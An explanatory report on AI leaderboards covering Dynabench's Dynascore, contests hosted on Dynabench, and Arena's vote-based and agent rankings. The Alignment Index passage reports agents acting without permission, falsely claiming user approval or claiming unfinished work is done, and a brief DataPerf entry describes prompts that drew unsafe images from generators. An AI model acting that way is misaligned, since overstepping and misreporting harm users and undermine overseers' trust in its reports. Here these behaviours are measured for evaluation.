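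Dynaboard could have avoided this by fixing its exchange rates in advance. But someone would then have had to decide how much a gigabyte of memory is worth, and Ma and colleagues did not want to impose a single view. Estimating the rates from the leaderboard makes the choice look less arbitrary, but the rates then depend on which models people happen to submit.

Very small differences in performance can also distort the exchange rate. Dynaboard ignores a pair of models only if their performance differs by less than 0.0001. If ALBERT and T5 had differed by 0.01 points instead of 0.13, the memory exchange rate would have been about 140 GB per point, and memory would have had almost no effect on the ranking. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many language datasets are too small for even a 0.1-point difference to be statistically significant. They kept the low threshold because they thought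 one that varied with dataset size would confuse users.

The default weights were meant to keep useless but efficient programs from ranking too high. They mostly worked, but on sentiment analysis the program that always gives the same answer scored 57.94 overall, ahead of FastText at 57.39. Its perfect scores for fairness and robustness made up for its lower F1, which was 35.93 against FastText's 53.32.

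Dynascores are also not comparable across tasks, because each task has its own exchange rates. DeBERTa's Dynascore was 71.31 on sentiment and 38.83 on inference, but its F1 scores on the two tasks were only 6.5 points apart. The metrics other than performance added about 33 points on sentiment and four on inference. Ma and colleagues chose not to combine the four tasks into one ranking, because some tasks are more closely correlated than others, which could bias the result. They also hoped to add Dynabench's validated model error rate as a performance metric for tasks that software cannot score.

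### Later work on combined rankings

Many other benchmarks do combine tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks vote and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only the order of the models on each task. Arrow's theorem, a famous result about voting, applies to the second kind. When there are at least three models and the tasks can rank them in any order, no method can always produce a consistent overall ranking that meets all of these conditions:

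- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task decides the ranking regardless of the others.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on any other model.

Benchmarks that use win rates break the last condition. A win rate is the share of comparisons with other models, across all tasks, that a model wins. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank three models:

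| Tasks | Order before | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| Four | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| Three | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| Two | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B tie for first place with ten wins each, and C has seven. B then beats the new model on all nine tasks, while A beats it on only six. B now leads with 19 wins to A's 16 (the paper prints 17 for A, which doesn't affect the order), although the original three models are still in the same order relative to each other on every task.

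Averaging accuracy scores avoids this problem because a model's average doesn't depend on which other models are submitted. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out averaging, which uses the scores themselves and not just their order. But averaging needs a common scale, which accuracy and memory use don't share. The Dynascore derives its common scale from the other submitted models, which makes it unstable.

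Averages can still be sensitive to how much each task counts. Zhang and Hardt measured this by replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which brings the models' scores closer together and so reduces the task's influence. They searched for the amounts of noise that changed the overall ranking most. That noise reversed the order of 11% of model pairs on GLUE and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where model rankings differed much more from task to task. These are extreme cases, in which almost all of a task's correct labels could be replaced. When at least half the labels had to stay intact, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard was 13%.

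The later work closest to Dynascore is *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), which combines accuracy, response time and answer length. It uses results from Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, which measures several properties of each model. For world history questions, *Beyond Arrow* ranks 15 models by their average position on the three metrics, then adds Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding a model caused reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects examined.

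Gordienko and colleagues prefer to compare two models at a time and favor the one that wins on more metrics. A third model can't affect that comparison, but the results may form a cycle, which leaves no consistent ranking to publish. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

Gordienko and colleagues proved that circular rankings cannot occur under certain conditions. One is that the number of metrics is odd and the models can be placed on a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric is best at a single point and gets worse the farther a model is from it in either direction. In tests with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, comparing models in pairs gave a consistent ranking about 81% of the time. When the ranking isn't consistent, they suggest looking for a model that beats every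 other, or publishing a shortlist whose members all beat everything outside it. Comparing models in pairs avoids exchange rates between metrics, but it ignores the size of each difference, so a model that is slightly faster gets the same credit as one that is ten times as fast.

Methods also differ in how hard they are to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place, assuming that training on a task's test data always makes the model the best at that task. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 when it used win rates. Win rates are therefore harder to manipulate by training on the test, although they are easier to disturb by entering another model.

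## Research contests hosted on Dynabench

From 2021, researchers used Dynabench to run contests on translation, training small language models and choosing training data. They mainly wanted its leaderboards and scoring servers, and nearly all of their contests used fixed tests. Facebook had built the platform so that people could look for failures in live models, but they did so in only one of these contests.

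### Setting up a task with Dynatask

Adding a task to Dynabench used to take months of programming. In 2022 Thrush and colleagues introduced Dynatask, which replaced most of that work with a short configuration file. An organizer first sent an administrator a proposal to approve, and the plan at the time was to accept every proposal that wasn't spam.

The file lists a model's inputs and outputs. For natural language inference, the inputs are two pieces of text and the output is one of three labels. The software uses the file to build the web pages where people write and check examples, and the system for uploading datasets and models. The organizer also chooses the metrics and a rule for combining them into a ranking, although in 2022 the only such rule was the Dynascore. If people will write questions against a model, the file also sets how the model's answer is judged. The answer may have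 to match the writer's exactly or share enough words with it, or the writer may decide whether it is correct.

Organizers could use only the parts of Dynabench they needed. They could rank models without collecting questions, or accept files of training data and have the platform train a model on each file and score it. They could also let contestants download logs of their models' results for debugging, although contestants may learn more about a hidden test from detailed logs than from a single score. By 2022 Dynabench had 24 tasks, including private ones.

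### WMT 2021: translating between 101 languages

In 2021, the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) included a contest in which a single model had to translate between many languages. Researchers at Facebook organized it and ran it on Dynabench. One task covered English and five languages of Central and South-Eastern Europe, and another covered English and five languages of South-East Asia. The full task covered all 101 languages in FLORES-101, or about 10,000 translation directions. FLORES-101 consists of 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews and related sites, with professional translations into the other languages.

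Teams uploaded models instead of translations, which let the organizers keep the test sentences secret. Each team wrapped its model in a handler, and Dynaboard ran it on a machine with one NVIDIA K80 graphics chip (Wenzek, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2021, *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Large-Scale Multilingual Machine Translation*). Teams often had to test several configurations before a model would run, so the organizers encouraged them to submit early.

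The organizers of WMT's *large scale multilingual translation task* accepted one model per day to limit tuning to the test. They also divided the contest into two stages. Until August 8, teams could submit repeatedly and receive scores on a hidden test set. From August 9 to 13, they could submit only once, and their models were scored on a different hidden test set. As with Kaggle's private scores, teams would then learn nothing from first-stage feedback about the particular sentences in the second stage. Wenzek and colleagues describe the end of the contest slightly differently, saying that each team marked one of its models as final.

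The ten teams submitted 151 models: 81 for the Asian task, 57 for the European task and 13 for the full task. As many as 16 arrived in one day, so the daily cap probably applied to each task separately. Thirteen models competed in the final ranking.

The metric was a version of BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words in a model's translation also appear in a human one. The score depends on how software divides text into words, which varies by language. The organizers therefore trained one program to split text in all 101 languages into pieces, and calculated BLEU from those pieces. Scores for different target languages were still not strictly comparable, so the organizers ranked models by their average score over the same set of languages.

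| Task | Microsoft | eBay | Third place | Larger baseline | Smaller baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and South-Eastern Europe | 37.59 | 34.96 | 31.86 | 28.23 | 21.33 |
| South-East Asia | 33.89 | 33.34 | 28.89 | 16.11 | 12.30 |
| All 101 languages | 16.63 | 7.55 | – | – | 6.05 |

Microsoft won all three tasks. Its lead in the Asian task was only 0.55 points, small enough that luck could matter if teams picked their final models using scores from the same test. Wenzek and colleagues give the improvement over the larger baseline in the European task as 3.6 points, but that figure matches the third-placed team's improvement, while Microsoft's was 9.4 points.

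The scores in the full task are low mainly because it includes many difficult languages. On the six languages of the European task, Microsoft's full-task model scored only about 4.7 points below that task's winner. Microsoft's large lead over eBay in the full task is harder to interpret, because the task did not restrict training data and Wenzek and colleagues found it hard to know what Microsoft's model had trained on. In the two smaller tasks, teams could use only public pretrained models and the training data that the organizers had listed.

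As Thrush and colleagues note, the contest's organizers used Dynabench to host and score models but not to collect data, so the test was static, though secret. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) describes later work on FLORES: an expansion to more than 40,000 translation directions, proposed corrections for four African languages, and new test data in Tuvan and Emakhuwa.

### BabyLM: uploading predictions

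Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models typically train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The BabyLM Challenge asks teams to train the best model they can on an amount of text closer to a child's. The first edition, in 2023, had a Strict track with 100 million words, a Strict-Small track with 10 million, and a Loose track that allowed 100 million words plus other material such as images or music.

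BabyLM teams uploaded a file of predictions to Dynabench, which did not run the models itself, and provided a link to their model (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). This was much like entering GLUE, and some of the test questions came from GLUE and SuperGLUE. The organizers removed questions containing words that were rare in the smaller training set, so BabyLM scores are not comparable with ordinary GLUE scores. The other main test was BLiMP, which contains pairs of similar sentences, only one of them grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

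The organizers worried that teams would tune their models to these well-known tests, so they released two more required tests two weeks before the original deadline. One extended BLiMP to questions and dialogue. The other, MSGS, gives a model training examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, then checks which rule it learned. BLiMP and its extension counted for 50% of the final score, the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks for 30%, and MSGS for 20%.

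The late tests decided the Strict track. The winner, ELC-BERT, scored 0.74 overall, and the runner-up, BootBERT, 0.70. BootBERT was ahead by 0.01 on both BLiMP and the GLUE tasks, so it would have won on the tests announced at the start. But on MSGS, ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and BootBERT 0.28. At a weight of 20%, that difference accounts for 0.038 points, almost the entire lead. Warstadt and colleagues chose the weights by judgment, though they found that a wide range of reasonable weights gave the same winners.

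A team could submit several models but enter only one in the competition. This limit must have applied to each track separately, because ELC-BERT won both Strict and Strict-Small. In all, 31 participants submitted 162 models. In Strict-Small, 29 participants submitted 118, or about four each. The limit kept a team from taking several places in a track with similar models, but a team could still try many versions and enter the best. Teams also had the evaluation code, so they could compare versions on their own computers without Dynabench recording the attempts.

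This arrangement caused a problem in 2024. That year's surprise test, EWoK, asked models to choose the more plausible of two pieces of text, and many teams reported scores of 60–70%. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the evaluation code had probably inflated these scores. When a model gave both options the same probability, the code always chose the same one instead of picking at random. After the organizers fixed this, most models scored 50–60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The organizers could check the reported scores because teams had provided their models and predictions.

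Warstadt and colleagues chose Dynabench because they wanted a "dynamic" leaderboard, meaning one that would accept models after the contest ended. The tests did not change in response to the models.

### DataPerf: uploading data

In DataPerf, contestants competed to choose or improve the training data, while the organizers kept the model and the training method fixed. Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2022), in *DataPerf*, describe five challenges:

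| Challenge | What contestants submitted | What determined the score |
|---|---|---|
| Speech selection | Up to 25 or 60 audio clips in each of three languages | F1 of word-recognition models trained on the clips |
| Image selection | Training images for "cupcake", "hawk" and "sushi" | Average F1 of models trained on the images |
| Data cleaning | A method for deciding which training labels to check first | Share of the data checked before a model was accurate enough |
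| Data acquisition | The number of examples to buy from each seller within a budget | Accuracy of a model trained on the purchases |
| Adversarial Nibbler | Seemingly safe prompts that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures | Number of failures confirmed by people, and the creativity of the prompts |

The first four challenges had fixed tests, but Adversarial Nibbler was closer to Dynabench's original purpose. Contestants typed prompts into live image generators and marked any unsafe pictures, and other people checked their choices. But the leaderboard rewarded contestants for finding failures, so a high score did not measure the quality of a contestant's own model.

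DataPerf's *Training Set Cleaning* challenge scored contestants' rankings of training images, some of which had wrong labels, rather than their models. The server corrected the labels one at a time in the ranked order and trained a new model after each correction. It stopped when a model reached 95% of the accuracy it would have had with entirely clean data. Mazumder and colleagues explain that contestants submitted their programs in containers so the server could run them on hidden tasks. MLCommons reports that the winner, a team from the company Akridata, needed to check only 11.58% of the data to reach that threshold. A random order would have required about 52%.

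Training new models for every submission is expensive, so the organizers gave contestants software for testing ideas on their own computers. This made it harder to keep the tests secret. In the speech challenge, contestants had to agree not to inspect the evaluation data. In the data-acquisition challenge, the organizers made the evaluation data public and hid the sellers' data instead. Contestants saw five examples from each seller, along with prices and summary statistics.

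Hanrui Lyu and Yifan Sun of Columbia University spent the whole budget on a single seller, which they chose by submitting different options to Dynabench and comparing the scores. A real buyer could learn how useful a seller's data was only by paying for it. MLCommons acknowledged that this was "not a practical approach" but said that the rules did not forbid it. The team reached 76.45% accuracy. Feiyang Kang of Virginia Tech reached 76.17% with a method that compared the sellers' data statistically, and the organizers declared the two entries co-winners because their scores were so close.

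A submission limit would have slowed the Columbia team's search. A final round with new sellers, like WMT's second hidden test set, would have made the earlier scores nearly useless. MLCommons put the Columbia team's improvement over the baseline at 7.92%, but Mazumder and colleagues report that buying at random from all the sellers gave an average accuracy of 75.1% across five simulated markets. If the figures are comparable, both winners beat random buying by only about one percentage point.

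In the other challenges, the contestants with the best leaderboard scores won. The contest ran from March 30 to May 26, 2023, with a live leaderboard. Paolo Climaco of the University of Bonn won the image selection challenge with an F1 of 81.00, and second place scored 78.98. The announcement gives these as each contestant's best result, so trying more versions could have helped.

### Dynabench after Meta

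MLCommons took over Dynabench from Meta and was hosting and maintaining it by the 2023 contests. BabyLM's organizers expected their leaderboard to stay open indefinitely, and MLCommons promised long-term support for the DataPerf leaderboard. It is unclear whether Dynabench still accepts submissions in 2026.

BabyLM, at least, has moved off Dynabench. In their April 2024 call for papers, *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues still told teams to submit through Dynabench, but the organizers collected that year's 64 models through OpenReview, a site for submitting and reviewing research papers. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) added an optional leaderboard on Hugging Face.

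In 2026, the organizers began requiring teams to upload their predictions to that leaderboard. Models uploaded after the deadline still appear on it but do not compete (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Teams must also provide copies of the model saved at set points during training, and the organizers again planned to release surprise tests shortly before the deadline. They no longer allow unlimited passes through the training data, because the 2024 results had favored teams with more computing power.

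A Chinese contest in 2026 also limited each team to one ranked system. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) records 74 result files (including reruns) from 18 teams, and a final leaderboard with 18 entries.

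## Arena: scoring models by users' votes

Arena is a website where people compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the one they prefer. Researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities opened it as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. It later became LMArena, turned into a company, and took its present name in January 2026. Its best-known leaderboards rank models by these votes. Because voters only choose the answer they prefer, Arena can score models on requests that have no correct answer, such as writing a poem.

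### One battle

Arena calls each comparison a battle. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describe the procedure:

1. A visitor types a prompt, for example asking for help declining a wedding invitation.
2. Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". One might be a short, warm note, and the other a choice of three drafts under bold headings.
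3. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models.
4. The visitor votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad.
5. Arena reveals the models' names, then picks new ones for the next battle.

Only votes that people cast before seeing the models' names count toward the ranking. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors can also choose two models and compare them openly, but those votes don't count. Visitors can also chat with a single model. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting the votes from those battles.

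Arena discards some votes before calculating the scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, one filter removes votes from conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, less than 4% of the total. Another filter limits the number of votes on the most common prompts and removes about 10%.

A developer can enter a model only if it is publicly available through released weights, an API or a public service. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score. Private variants have different rules and are the subject of a separate dispute.

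### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins would be a misleading score, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the scores of models A and B, the probability that A wins a vote between them is

1/(1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

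The 400 comes from Elo, the chess rating system whose scale Arena borrowed. If A leads by 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, so A should win 1/(1 + 0.75) of the votes, or about 57%.

| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula also predicts the results of battles that have not happened. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of its votes against C. Real votes rarely match these predictions exactly. Suppose A wins 64% against B, B wins 64% against C, and A wins only 70% against C, with equal numbers of votes for each pair. No three scores match all these results, so the software picks the scores that make the full set of votes most likely. Here it would put A about 83 points above B and B about 83 points above C, which predicts 62%, 62% and 72%.

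Arena's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change them. Arena needs a fixed point for the scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that Arena fixed the score of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. A score of 1,400 therefore does not by itself measure how many questions a model gets right.

The formula covers only votes with a winner, so ties need separate treatment. Suppose A gets 42 wins, 28 losses and 30 ties against B. If each tie counts as half a win for both, A's share is 57% and its rating lead is about 50 points. Leaving the ties out raises its share to 60% and its lead to about 70 points.

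Arena originally updated its scores after each vote, as chess ratings do, which gives recent results more influence. It now fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that this lets the scores settle as votes accumulate, which updating after each vote does not, but prevents them from adapting when the data change.

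### How certain a score is

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score to show how much chance in the voting could have moved it. Suppose a new model has 1,000 decisive votes, all against equally strong opponents whose scores are well established. Chance could easily move its share of wins by three percentage points either way, which is about 22 points on Arena's scale. Narrowing those 22 points to five would take about 19,000 decisive votes.

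When LMArena released its ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, in December 2025, it published example scores from about 140,000 battles. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points, and Grok 4 is third with 1,093. The 31-point gap means that Gemini should win about 54% of decisive votes between them. The interval around Gemini's score runs from 1,118 to 1,131, and the interval around Grok's runs from 1,078 to 1,108.

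Arena also turns these intervals into a range of possible ranks, which it calls the rank spread. Grok's best possible rank is second, because only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies entirely above Grok's. To find Grok's worst possible rank, Arena assumes that its true score is at the bottom of its interval and every other model's is at the top. Seven of the other nine models in the published list would then be ahead, so Grok could rank as low as eighth.

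*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* shows that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model ranks first. The confidence intervals cover only random variation in the votes, so they can be narrow even if the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions are wrong.

### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

To rank all the models together, Arena needs votes that connect them, either directly or through a chain of shared opponents. If A and B only faced each other, and C and D did the same, there would be no way to tell from the votes whether A was stronger than C. A comparison through a chain is uncertain if any link has few votes. Arena's rules require at least one public model in every battle, so unreleased models never face each other and are compared through public ones.

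The choice of battles also must not favor some models over others. In 2024, Arena favored pairs whose results were still uncertain. In simulations by Chiang and colleagues, picking pairs at random took 54% more votes than this method to estimate the win rates of individual pairs equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the models' scores. LMArena said in 2025 that it showed new and highly ranked models more often, partly because visitors wanted to try them.

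The Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe voters perfectly, so how often Arena pairs particular models can affect their scores as well as the size of the confidence intervals. To correct for this, Arena gives less weight to each vote from a frequent pairing. If a model meets one opponent 900 times and another 100 times, each vote from the rarer pairing gets nine times the weight, so the two opponents count equally. This widens the confidence interval, because much of the score rests on 100 votes. Arena says the weighting keeps scores unbiased however it samples the models, though *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes its unequal sampling and retirement of models.

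The third assumption is that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. Voters with different tastes can break this rule. Suppose a third of them rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The best-fitting scores would be equal, even though each pairing has a clear winner.

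*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) found more of these cycles in Arena's votes than chance would produce if each model had a single strength. They appeared to be most common for coding prompts, where they accounted for 8.1% of the pattern in the results, compared with 4.5% expected by chance. The coding difference alone was not statistically significant, and the overall evidence weakened when ties counted as half wins. A single score therefore seems to approximate the votes well but omit some real differences in taste.

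### Changing prompts and voters

Since visitors write their own prompts, Arena's test changes every day. This makes it hard for a model to memorize answers, but a developer can still train it for the kinds of request that visitors often make, and Arena shares some of its conversations with developers. LMArena said in 2025 that about 70% of each month's prompts were new, and argued that this made it impossible for a model to prepare for them.

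The mix of requests can greatly affect a model's score. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on movie recommendations, which would be leads of about 590 and 23 points on Arena's scale. The samples were small, but they show how a larger share of coding prompts could raise a model's score without any change in the model.

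Arena caused a shift of this kind in May 2026, when it began counting battles that start during ordinary chats. These conversations tend to be longer and harder, and to involve more coding. Arena warned that scores might move slightly as it added votes from the previous months.

Voters change too, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* concludes that their standards have risen over time. Rising standards may not affect a ranking much, because each voter judges both answers by the same standard, but they make it harder to tell from the votes alone whether a model has become worse.

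### Adjusting for length and formatting

The two replies about the wedding invitation differ in appearance as well as content. A visitor may prefer three neatly formatted drafts to one short note even if the note is better written. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, began separating these effects in *Does style matter?*

The method adds features of the answers' style to the Bradley-Terry model. If *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the models' strengths, *z* is the difference in style and *g* is the effect of style on voters, the probability that A wins becomes

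1/(1 + *e*^(−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *gz*))).

The software estimates *g* and the models' strengths together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model writes them, *g* for length will be positive, and a model that always writes long answers will get less credit for its wins.

LMSYS measured the difference in length relative to the total length of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS compared the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases in the same way, then put all four measures on a common scale.

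Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficient for lists was 0.031, and those for headings and bold text were smaller. When two models were equally strong, one extra unit of length on the common scale raised a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, as much as a 43-point rating lead would.

The adjustment dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

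But a longer answer may have won because it explained a calculation that the shorter one left out, and the adjustment would treat part of that advantage as a preference for length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomized trials. Style also influences votes differently across tasks, which is why LMArena returned its leaderboard for search tools to unadjusted scores in August 2025.

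Arena has since used the same method for other biases. When it added battles from ordinary chats, it found that voters favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

### What the votes measure

Chiang and colleagues compared visitors' votes with the judgments of graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each battle and looked up factual claims. Each battle paired GPT-4-Turbo with one of two weaker models. Visitors agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of this gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

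The agreement between visitors and students is less impressive than it looks because both groups usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo. It won about 76% to 81% of the visitors' votes and 83% to 89% of the students'. If the two groups had voted independently at those rates, they would still have agreed about 67% to 75% of the time, ignoring ties. The experiment shows that visitors can recognize a much better model, but it is weak evidence about whether they can judge between close competitors.

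Visitors' votes also understated the stronger model's lead. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of their votes against Llama-2-13B, which corresponds to a lead of 254 points, while the students' votes gave it a lead of between 329 and 370 points. Missed errors would shrink the lead, because the better model would win fewer votes for its accuracy.

The voters are not a random sample of AI users. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. Visitors vote without pay. LMArena regards this as a sign of genuine interest, but it also means the ranking reflects the preferences of people who enjoy testing chatbots.

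In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes. It also introduced AutoEval that month to score new models before enough people have voted on them. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, AutoEval uses reward models, which are programs trained on millions of votes to predict which answer people would prefer. AutoEval is faster than voting, but because it is trained on votes, it may miss the same errors that voters do.

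### Organized voting

Anyone can vote, so a group could try to raise a model's rank by voting for it regardless of the answers. Hiding the models' names makes this harder but not impossible. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration with Arena's developers, reports identifying a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. In the paper's simulations, roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the order of leading models, and larger changes in rank took a few thousand.

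Other estimates vary with the method and the models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in tests on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes that hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's ranking. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculated how many forged votes a result could withstand. Its method could guarantee the order of some well-separated pairs of models against about 2,000 forged votes, but could not guarantee the order of the closest pairs at all.

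In November 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues) reported larger effects. Dishonest votes, carefully chosen prompts and added models could each raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and by up to 45 when combined. These tests used a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, and dishonest votes could make up as much as 10% of the total. Moving a model as far on the live site, which has collected millions of votes, would probably take many more dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues attribute the weakness to the Bradley-Terry method of combining results, which makes a model's rank depend partly on how its rivals do against other models.

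None of these experiments affected the real leaderboard, and Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate it. At the time, Arena limited how fast people could vote, used software to block bots and checked for malicious users. It was also adding reCAPTCHA tests and logins. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

Finding such users is difficult. Chiang and colleagues tested an early detector on 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Arena's current filter may work better, but the company has not published comparable figures in its changelog.

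### How Arena differs from Dynabench

Dynabench and Arena both collect new questions from people talking to live models. Dynabench's writers tried to make a model fail, and other people checked whether it had. Arena's visitors usually want help or are curious, and nobody checks their votes. Arena's prompts are therefore closer to everyday use, but a high score shows that people preferred a model's answers, not that the answers were right.

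Dynabench could test a new model on questions from earlier rounds, because each had a confirmed answer. On Arena, a vote applies only to the two answers that the visitor saw, so a new model has to collect its own votes. This makes it hard to overfit to particular questions. Arena's scores also have no maximum, so the leaderboard cannot saturate in the usual sense. However, if voters came to judge the leading models equally good, their scores would converge and no longer distinguish them.

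### Scoring agents

Comparing two answers side by side is impractical when an AI agent spends an hour building a website. In June 2026 Arena introduced a method for ranking agents, which write code, search the web and use other tools. Each user works with one agent, and Arena chooses the model it runs on at random without revealing the model's name. Arena ranks the models by what happens during these sessions, so it needs no votes between pairs and doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model.

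Arena originally measured five things:

- whether users marked their tasks as successful
- whether they praised the agent more than they complained
- whether the agent fixed mistakes when users corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from errors in commands
- whether it tried to use tools that did not exist

For each measure, Arena calculates how much better or worse a model does than the average model, then averages the results into one figure called net improvement. If users confirm success in 70% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 60%, the model gets +10 on that measure. Arena assigns models at random, so no model systematically gets easier users or tasks. It gives recent sessions more weight so that the scores reflect changes in the models and how people use them.

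On August 13, 2026, after nearly 1.8 million sessions, Arena's agent leaderboard showed a net improvement of 12.19% for Claude Opus 5, at an average cost of $1.78 per task, and 10.86% for GPT 5.6 Sol, at $1.38 per task.

Two of the original measures gave agents no credit for avoiding mistakes. The score for handling corrections covered only the moments after a user had pointed out a mistake, so an agent that made many mistakes had many chances to do well, while one that made none got no credit. The score for recovering from command errors likewise ignored sessions without errors. Leaving out these sessions also weakened the benefit of random assignment, because the sessions that Arena compared depended on which mistakes each model had made. Arena changed both measures in the fall of 2026, so agents now get credit for avoiding mistakes.

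In November, Arena dropped its measure of errors involving nonexistent tools, which leading models now rarely make. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* record that Arena also changed how it calculates the overall score. Previously, adding a strong model raised the average and lowered every other model's score, much as new entries changed the scores on Dynaboard. Arena now measures scores against a fixed set of established models. At the time of the change, the ranking covered more than 10.9 million sessions.

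Users can't report a failure they don't notice. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents act without permission, falsely say the user approved something, or claim to have finished work that is incomplete. In one of Arena's examples, a user asks whether a newsletter has been scheduled yet, and the agent responds by scheduling it.

At first, Arena relied partly on users' objections to find these failures. Since November, AI models from several companies have reviewed each sampled session in full, and a session counts as a failure only if most of them classify it as one. The new method finds more failures, so most models' failure rates rose when Arena adopted it, although the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

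## The dispute over private variants on Arena

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Arena says Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared as "Nano-Banana" during testing in 2025. A company can test many of these private variants and choose to release only the one that scored highest. In spring 2025, after Meta entered an unusual version of its Llama 4 model, researchers and Arena's organizers argued over whether selecting models this way makes the ranking unfair.

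### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and announced an Arena score of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model on Arena was an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, different from the one anyone could download. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but many readers missed it.

LMArena, as Arena was then called, said Meta should have made the difference between the experimental model and the downloadable version clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, which showed long, chatty answers full of emojis. It also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

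### Counting the private variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena's main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March, and the startup Reka had one. The researchers found none from academic labs. They based the main counts on about 5,800 battles collected from the site, so they may have missed some variants.

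The full study drew on records of two million battles and covered 243 public models from 42 developers. Eight of its 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. In 2024 they noticed that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few battles, and learned about private testing when they asked Arena's organizers why. They disclosed this in the paper.

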